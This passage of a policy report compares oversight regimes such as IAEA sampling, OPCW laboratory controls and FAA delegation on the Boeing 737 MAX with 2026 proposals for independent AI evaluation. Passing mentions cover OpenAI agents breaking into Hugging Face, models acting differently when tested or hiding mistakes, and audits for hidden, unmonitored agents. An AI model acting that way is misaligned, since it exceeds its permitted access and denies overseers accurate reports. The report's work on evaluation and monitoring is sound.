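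The IAEA relies on outside laboratories to analyze most of its environmental samples. Its own laboratories at Seibersdorf analyze nearly all the samples of nuclear material but have capacity for no more than 20% of the environmental ones, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The number of environmental samples had doubled in a decade to about 600 a year, while the number of outside laboratories, which had to take at least 480 of them, had barely grown. In a letter published by Microscopy Australia, the agency told a team at the University of Western Australia that few laboratories could provide the methods it needed.

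The US government owns about a quarter of the laboratories in the network and could withdraw them. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, by SRNL, an American national laboratory in the network, counts 26 laboratories in 14 countries. Six belong to the US Department of Energy and one to the US armed forces. The IAEA also depends on its members for money, and it acknowledges that funding for inspections has not kept up with demand.

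This dependence is less dangerous than an AI institute's dependence on a developer, because the inspected country usually doesn't analyze its own samples. Iran, for example, can't punish an unwelcome result by closing a laboratory in Australia. The codes also make it harder for a laboratory to bias its results for or against a country, since its analysts don't know where a swipe came from.

In 2003, inspectors took swipes at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran had kept them from sampling there for months and had renovated the building, but the swipes still carried particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed secondhand centrifuge parts from abroad. To check this, the agency needed parts from Pakistan, the suspected source, which agreed to send some in 2005. The comparison mostly supported Iran's explanation. The inspectors had found the particles without Iran's help, but they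 needed Pakistan's help to establish where most of them came from.

### A chemical sample from Salisbury to The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also has its own laboratory. It uses designated laboratories in its member states for formal off-site analysis. In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated for environmental samples (OPCW, 2026).

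The OPCW regularly tests the quality of these laboratories. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says a laboratory must be accredited and pass the organization's proficiency tests, which cover sample handling and the written report as well as the chemistry. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one such test at Lawrence Livermore, an American laboratory. Its chemists had 15 days to find any suspect compounds in six samples. To stay designated, a laboratory needed at least two A grades and one B over three years.

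The OPCW relies on its members to set these tests as well. One laboratory prepares the samples and another grades the answers. WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* reports that Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, which is itself designated, helped design and ship the 56th test. If a laboratory fails, the Director-General may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

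The best-known use of the system began in March 2018, when someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, accused Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification. The samples went through four stages:

1. An OPCW team took blood from the three people affected, one of them a police officer, and environmental samples from contaminated places. The team kept a record of who held each sample at every moment. It also asked for a share of the samples that British officials had already taken, known as split samples, so that it could compare the two sets.
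2. The team's samples went to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, which prepared them for the designated laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two of these for any analysis away from the site.
3. Under the usual procedure, which *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes, a designated laboratory receives three containers without labels. One holds the real sample, one a control and one a blank. A laboratory that reports a poison in the blank has contaminated its equipment or made a mistake, and one that misses the chemical in the control has used a method that doesn't work.
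4. The laboratories reported to the OPCW, which published a summary on 12 April. It confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it.

Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, announced that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ in the control sample to test the Swiss chemists, who had correctly found it. The public saw only the summary and had to take the OPCW's word for this, but member governments could read the full report.

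The laboratories in this process did not need Russia's or Britain's permission to publish, and none could decide the result alone. Britain's own experts at Dstl could have done the chemical analysis, but their findings would not have settled an argument between Britain and Russia.

The OPCW has been much less successful at finding what countries leave out of their declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which the OPCW helped destroy. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. As in Iraq, inspectors had verified an incomplete declaration. Any member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

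The laboratories had to be ready long before anyone needed them. By May 2003, six years after the convention took effect, they had analyzed only samples from tests and exercises, according to Livermore's magazine, S&TR (2003).

### Sensors for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization avoids much of its dependence on the countries it monitors by measuring from a distance. Its network will have 337 facilities when complete, most of them stations that detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. Stations in many countries record the same explosion, so a country can't hide a test by falsifying its own data. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has not signed the treaty. However, the host countries operate the stations and can stop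 sending data. Several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data in August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site. The organization also can't send inspectors to suspicious sites, because the treaty can't enter into force until the remaining required countries ratify it.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA relies on the company for nearly all the evidence, because the company designs and pays for the clinical trials. But the FDA receives data on individual patients, which its own statisticians reanalyze, and it can inspect the clinics that ran the trials. If the evidence is missing or poor, the FDA can refuse approval, and the company earns nothing from the drug.

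The FDA also depends on drug companies for money. Reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991, and both patients and companies wanted them done faster. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay for each application so the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to finish most reviews by a deadline. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept it at six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

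A full application now costs more than $4 million, and fees pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays the same whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so the agency loses no fee revenue from a single rejection. The weakness is that the law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal. If a renewal failed, the FDA would lack the money for a large part of its staff.

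The arrangement sped up reviews, as patients and companies had asked. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001. Any harm from the deadlines has to be weighed against the large benefit to a sick person of getting an effective drug 14 months earlier.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for such harm with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They used approval times for all the new drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the law took effect, approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

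| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of these would be. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn. The data are compatible with odds anywhere from slightly higher to more than 20 times as high.

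The FDA disputed the data at once. According to CTV News, the agency published its own count, which also showed more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, said it would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter and his colleagues rechecked their figures and stood by them. There were so few withdrawals that classifying a handful of drugs differently could change the result. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

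Hard cases may also explain part of the link. Reviewers approve a clearly safe and effective drug early and spend longer on a doubtful one, so approvals near the deadline include more doubtful drugs, which might cause more problems even if nobody rushed. A similar problem affects comparisons between faster and slower routes to approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs approved by faster routes more often need safety actions later. But the FDA uses these routes for serious diseases, where it deliberately accepts more uncertainty.

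The bunching is hard to explain without the deadlines, so the deadlines clearly changed how the FDA worked. The study could not show whether the fees did too, because the same law introduced both. Critics had charged from the beginning that the fees made the FDA too dependent on drug companies, but a tax-funded agency might have rushed just as much under the same deadlines.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

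The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, and it has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work for more than 50 years. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they checked whether a design met the agency's rules. They were meant to handle the familiar, low-risk parts while the FAA's own engineers kept the new and critical ones.

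Delegating certification to aircraft manufacturers has a respectable safety record. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is very critical of delegation but acknowledges that American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

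The arrangement failed over a piece of software on the 737 MAX. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus and gave the old 737 larger engines, which it had to mount further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise too far in some maneuvers. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to a fact sheet from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020), this contradicted an FAA requirement.

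Boeing learned in November 2012 that an MCAS malfunction could be dangerous. In a simulator that month, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

Boeing mentioned the MCAS software to FAA officials in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasize it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new would bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. They asked an authorized representative, who agreed that this was acceptable. The House committee concedes that the description was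 technically accurate and that some documents Boeing gave the FAA called MCAS new.

The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS but later delegated final approval to Boeing. It also delegated more of the 737 MAX program as a whole, going from 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

Boeing's representatives noticed the problems. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave false readings, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Neither concern reached the FAA, because the representatives had no duty to report it.

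On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail further. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee could not determine whether the pilot did. Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard of the change, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training had not.

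The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, killing 346 people on board. The FAA examined the software in detail only after the first crash.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure that authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf, were independent enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA was poorly placed to notice such pressure. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA's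 Boeing office had 47 staff for about 1,500 authorized representatives, or one for every 32.

The House committee called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". MCAS is a doubtful example, because nobody has shown that FAA officials understood the danger and gave way to Boeing. They mostly didn't know about it, partly because Boeing chose not to draw attention to it. Two other cases in the committee's report fit Carpenter and Moss's definition better. FAA engineers objected to the protection of a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and to the lightning protection on Boeing's 787, and their managers overruled them in Boeing's favor. According to the committee, Boeing had asked the managers to do so. If so, the industry's actions changed safety decisions more than once, which is stronger evidence of capture than anything published so far about an AI institute. However, the committee's Democratic staff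 wrote the report, and the managers may have had technical reasons that it undervalues.

### The reforms of 2020 and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Before it delegates certain safety findings, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules address the 2012 simulator test and the 2013 decision on wording quite directly.

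The act left delegation in place because the FAA would have needed many more engineers to do without it. Congress instead tried to protect the people who work for manufacturers but do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA can impose larger fines on a manufacturer that puts undue pressure on them. Larger fines were certainly needed. Boeing had just settled two cases, both involving allegations of such pressure, for $1.21 million, or about half an hour of gross profit at its 2018 rate.

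Progress since then has been slow. In 2021 the inspector general concluded that the delegation program still did not prevent the representatives from having conflicting duties, and that interference with them "remains a concern", according to AINonline (2021). An expert panel required by the act reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews, and made 53 recommendations in a report published by the FAA. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA still doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

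In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS. The accident again raised the question of how closely the FAA was watching Boeing. That October, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that these processes were not effective.

The inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is that the FAA update its rule for adding new technology to an old design, as Boeing did when it put MCAS on the 737. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume some of its own final safety approvals of new aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing taking alternate weeks. Alternating lets the FAA compare its findings with Boeing's, which it had no way to do for MCAS.

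### Comparing the designs

| Body | Legal access | Own instruments | Duplicate testing | Who pays | Control of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Treaty right, wider under the Additional Protocol | Laboratory at Seibersdorf, too small for most swipes | Several laboratories, coded samples | Member states | Employs its inspectors, but a country can refuse individuals |
| OPCW | Treaty right | Laboratory in the Netherlands | At least two laboratories, with hidden controls | Member states | As at the IAEA |
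| Test-ban organization | No inspections until the treaty enters into force | Worldwide sensors | Many stations record one event | Member states | Host countries run the stations |
| FDA | Can refuse approval | Its own analysis of the company's data | Reanalysis, but seldom a new trial | Mostly companies | Employs its reviewers |
| FAA | Can refuse approval | Some test flights | Little for MCAS before the crashes | Mostly taxes | Boeing employed most of those checking its aircraft |

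The FAA had the legal power to demand any document about MCAS and to refuse to certify the aircraft without it, but its engineers didn't know which document to ask for. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where it could request a special inspection but didn't know where to send the inspectors. The EU AI Office's new power to demand a model's weights would not solve this problem for AI. Someone still has to suspect something first, which is why the conversations between evaluators and company staff matter so much.

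Who employed the people doing the checking seems to have mattered more than who funded the regulator. The FDA gets its money largely from industry fees, but its reviewers work only for the government. The FAA got its money mainly from taxes on air travel, but most of the people checking the 737 MAX worked for Boeing. The FAA had the clearer failure. Two agencies are too few to prove a rule, though, and the FAA's failure may be clearer partly because a crash is easier to trace to its cause than a heart attack in someone who took a painkiller.

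Duplicate testing has the best record for its cost. The OPCW's controls require little more than an extra container, and in the Salisbury case they helped the organization answer a public attack on its findings. They work only because the people who run the test already know the right answer. An AI institute could similarly plant a known flaw in a model and ask several teams to find it. A team that missed the flaw would have weaker grounds for reporting that a model in a real inspection had none.

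Countries also have some say over who inspects them. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. Under the EU's stricter rule for AI evaluations, a company can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IAEA and the OPCW inspect states, which accepted inspection when they joined a treaty. AI companies can't join treaties, so an international AI overseer modeled on the IAEA, as has been proposed, would need a company's home government to agree to inspection and then make the company cooperate. It would depend on both the government and the company for access to each model. The FDA and the FAA are closer precedents for the AI Office because they oversee companies directly, but their power comes from controlling access to a market, and a UN body doesn't have that control.

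An inspector of an AI company would also have less independent help than the IAEA has. When the IAEA inspects Iran, it can send swipe samples to laboratories in a dozen countries that want to know the truth about Iran. In an inspection of Anthropic, most of the people who understand the company's models would work for Anthropic or a competitor, and the US government would have its own interests in who sees the results.

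AI models also change faster than anything these bodies test. Inspectors can still detect an old workshop by its uranium dust after a decade, and an approved drug remains the same molecule. The FDA's standard review takes 10 months. A review of that length that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would end in February 2027, but Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 by September.

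The redesign of MCAS is the closest parallel in these cases to a new checkpoint of an AI model. The FAA official who approved the change to the manual had an earlier, weaker version of the software in mind, and the mistake happened within a single morning. AI developers change their models constantly, so an approval would have to name the exact version it covers.

Chemists can also agree on what they are looking for, so any competent laboratory should get the same answer about whether a sample contains a Novichok agent. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but no treaty sets a threshold for judging whether that is too many. Unlike a nerve agent, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

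Laboratories can share an AI model more easily than a dust swipe or a blood sample. Dividing a physical sample leaves less for each laboratory, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly. Institutes in London, Brussels and Nairobi could run the same tests on identical copies and compare their results within days. They could confirm that the copies matched by computing a short digital fingerprint of each file. An institute that reaches the model only through the developer's servers can't compute that fingerprint, and has to trust the company that it is testing the same model as the other institutes.

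## Designs proposed for independent evaluation of AI

Most designs proposed in 2026 are meant to give evaluators more access to a company's models, more independence from the company, or both. They mainly concern American companies and private auditors, so a UN body or a foreign institute would gain less from some of them than an American evaluator would.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main technical reason for this arrangement. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but such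 tests could not have prevented OpenAI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of testing organizations, followed on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

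1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
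4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues even after such a report.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one on one.

A company that met all five conditions would give evaluators access to unreleased models, internal evidence and candid staff, none of which they can get elsewhere, but the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the regulator, and plant operators must admit them by law, whereas an AI company can end the arrangement or choose a different evaluator.

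The first two trials were small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

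On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators receive only "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use.

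Under the publication terms, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can report something an employee tells it, such as that a team switched off a monitor to save time, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so.

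Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, fits the letter's first condition less well than the others. The main audience for its assessments will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

No UN body or national institute is among the four. Public bodies will benefit only from what the evaluators publish, so they will depend on organizations that depend on OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would help. They also want evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but don't assume it would be an international one.

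### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The letter names AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main requirements. The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and needs enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results. It must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings. An institute given two days and a fixed list of permitted questions would not meet the standard, but it could cite AEF-1 when asking for more time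 and fewer restrictions.

The letter lists three early adopters. Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how models respond to people with mental health problems, METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, refers to it in its principles. All three helped found the Forum, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), so their use is only weak evidence that the standard appeals to others. The same paper reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. This endorsement matters more because the Office could expect the evaluators it deals with to follow those provisions.

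Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month or is negotiating for a job there can answer no. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still answered no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well; *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

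The standard also prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not prohibit its rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now assess OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman points out that nothing published shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also objects that donors to an evaluator can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

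Bak-Coleman's examples don't establish his conclusion that the standard disguises evaluations that industry has captured, because he identifies no finding that these ties changed. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators disclose potential conflicts, and his link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures. The gaps he found are still worth closing, and asking about the last four years would have little downside, because it would not exclude former employees of AI companies.

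AEF-1 has a more basic limit that better wording can't fix. Evaluators adopted the standard among themselves, so it doesn't oblige a company to readmit them after a critical report. It also doesn't help an institute that has no access, because, as Adan and colleagues put it, the standard presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be assessed.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator's report is easier to use if readers know how much the evaluator had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit can give. The access levels AL1 to AL3, by contrast, describe what an evaluator of a model receives. In an audit, as the paper uses the term, outsiders with deep access to confidential information check a company's safety and security claims. The audit covers the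 company's practices as a whole and includes models it uses only internally.

The levels are fairly abstract, so suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally.

| Level | What an auditor could verify | What the auditor would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The monitor catches planted misbehavior in a system the company provides | Other teams in the company use the same monitor |
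| AAL-2 | Interviews, internal records and the allocation of computing power are consistent with the claim across the company | The records are complete and genuine |
| AAL-3 | Data the auditor collects directly from all the relevant systems show no unmonitored agents | Nobody has gone to great lengths to hide a system |
| AAL-4 | The company is not running hidden agents, even if it tries to deceive the auditor | Very little |

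Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best existing practice as of January 2026, and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and access to a private version of the company's risk report, but it concentrated on one question. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. This seriously limits any international agreement, because governments that distrust each other would want to rule out deception, and only AAL-4 can do that.

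An audit at any level can go out of date within days. The paper therefore recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, an auditor's approval of the monitor for one model would end when the company replaced that model.

Lawmakers have begun to require audits, though they do not require these levels. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American laws and bills. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. California has created an official designation for organizations that verify AI systems, but does not require companies to use them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organizations that the Commerce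 Department licenses.

A partial technical solution already exists for keeping test questions secret from the company. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. An institute with this protection could reuse its tests but would still need Google to supply the model.

### A clearinghouse to choose the evaluators

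The Illinois law makes audits compulsory but lets each company hire its own auditor, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose removing that incentive by putting a federal body between companies and their auditors.

The clearinghouse would accredit auditors that met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund these auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign one whenever a company needed an audit. The company would still pay indirectly, but it could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract or drop a strict one.

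This provides money and some independence but not access, because the assigned auditor still has to work with whatever the company provides. The clearinghouse could require full cooperation as a condition of membership, but a company could then leave. If four companies paid equal fees and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. The company with the most to hide would also have the least reason to join. A compulsory fee would solve both problems, but Congress would have to impose it.

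Government control creates another dependence. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. They see private auditors under federal oversight as a way to preserve neutral technical judgment. But an administration that could influence the clearinghouse could also influence which auditors are sent to which companies. Assigning qualified auditors at random would reduce this risk if there were enough of them.

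The clearinghouse is still a proposal, and its effect on foreign institutes would be indirect. They could give more weight to an audit if the company had not chosen the auditor, but they would still need their own agreements to run their own tests.

### A UN testing unit

*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, an essay in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, makes the most direct proposal for an international organization. In the essay, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues that the UN concentrates on how people use AI and is absent from the places where companies build and evaluate it. He suggests that the UN80 reform create a small permanent evaluation unit from resources the UN already has, such as the International Computing Centre (UNICC). AI companies would then be invited to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American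 institutes to the new unit.

Accascina thinks companies would have reasons to accept a UN evaluation. It would give them a credential respected outside Britain and America, and it could spare them separate deals with many countries. He answers the objection that the United States and China would never agree by arguing that international nuclear inspection looked just as impossible in 1953, yet the IAEA existed four years later. That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the treaty that obliged most countries to accept the agency's inspections dates from 1968.

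Without access agreements, the unit could do several useful things:

- It could test open-weight models on its own machines, and closed models that are on general sale as an ordinary customer.
- It could test them in languages and situations that the developers neglect, such as whether a model gives safe medical advice in Kiswahili.
- It could collect reports of AI incidents from all UN members, for which Accascina says no shared system exists.
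- It could examine the evidence behind companies' published safety claims and tell smaller countries which claims an outsider has confirmed.
- It could prepare tests in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) already offers guidance for outside evaluators.

The unit could not test an unreleased closed model, a model restricted to approved partners or a version without safeguards. AISI and CAISI have built their reputations on these tests. People who expected the same assurance from the unit would be disappointed, and a UN label on a test of the public version could make a company's model look more thoroughly examined than it was.

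The experience of Kenya's AI institute suggests that the unit also risks taking part in evaluations without controlling them. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources behind it never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which may leave out some of what the Kenyans did.

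A UN unit would therefore need its own budget and computing power, and the right to publish without a developer's approval. UNICC could supply the computing power if it had enough suitable machines of its own. If it relied on free cloud credits from Microsoft or Google, those companies could stop the work by not renewing them. The unit would also need to design some of its own tests. The same study gives the EU AI Office as an example of an evaluator that did not, because it ran tests that others had designed for a joint exercise.

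No company has publicly accepted Accascina's invitation, and the UN has not created the unit. The version without access agreements would need only a mandate and money, so it is the more realistic start. It would also show AI companies what the unit could do before they decided whether to trust it with more access.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models would be the unit's most dependable supply, because a developer can't take back a copy that the UN has already downloaded. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN's scientific panel said in a brief published on 22 November 2026 that countries can adapt open models to local needs at modest cost, using rented computing power and well-chosen local data. The panel added that countries still have to invest in skills and institutions. The brief is about building useful systems rather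 than testing dangerous ones, but an evaluator needs much the same skills to run and modify a model.

How well open models can substitute for closed ones depends partly on how far behind they are. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on general sale, and the best American open model was about six months behind. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October, which is within AISI's estimate of four to seven. These figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can already test, so the gap is larger for models that only the companies can use.

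If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in hacking, an institute that relied on open models would first see hacking ability like Mythos Preview's in October or November 2026, after Anthropic had released two successors. The institute's warning would come too late for the first defenders, but it would still help everyone prepare for when criminals could download a model with the same ability.

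Even if open models were as capable as closed ones, testing them would show an institute what AI of that strength can do in general, but not whether a particular company's next model is safe to release. Two models with equal benchmark scores can behave differently because their developers trained them on different data and rewarded different behavior. For example, only one of them may hide its mistakes. Tests of an open model also would not cover the closed model's own safeguards. And some of the danger comes from how a company uses a model internally, including what it lets its agents do without human approval.

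Open models also involve some dependence. The developer can stop publishing new ones, or its government can forbid it to publish them. Within a year of either, the old copies would be poor guides to the newest closed models.

### Security, cost and scarce staff

Wider access gives more people a chance to steal or misuse a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defense institute RUSI, sort the risks into seven categories, any of which could help someone turn a model into a weapon. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, or tamper with it. An evaluator's work could reveal a way around its safeguards or accidentally expose confidential information. Attackers could steal an evaluator's login, and access could remain open after the test ends.

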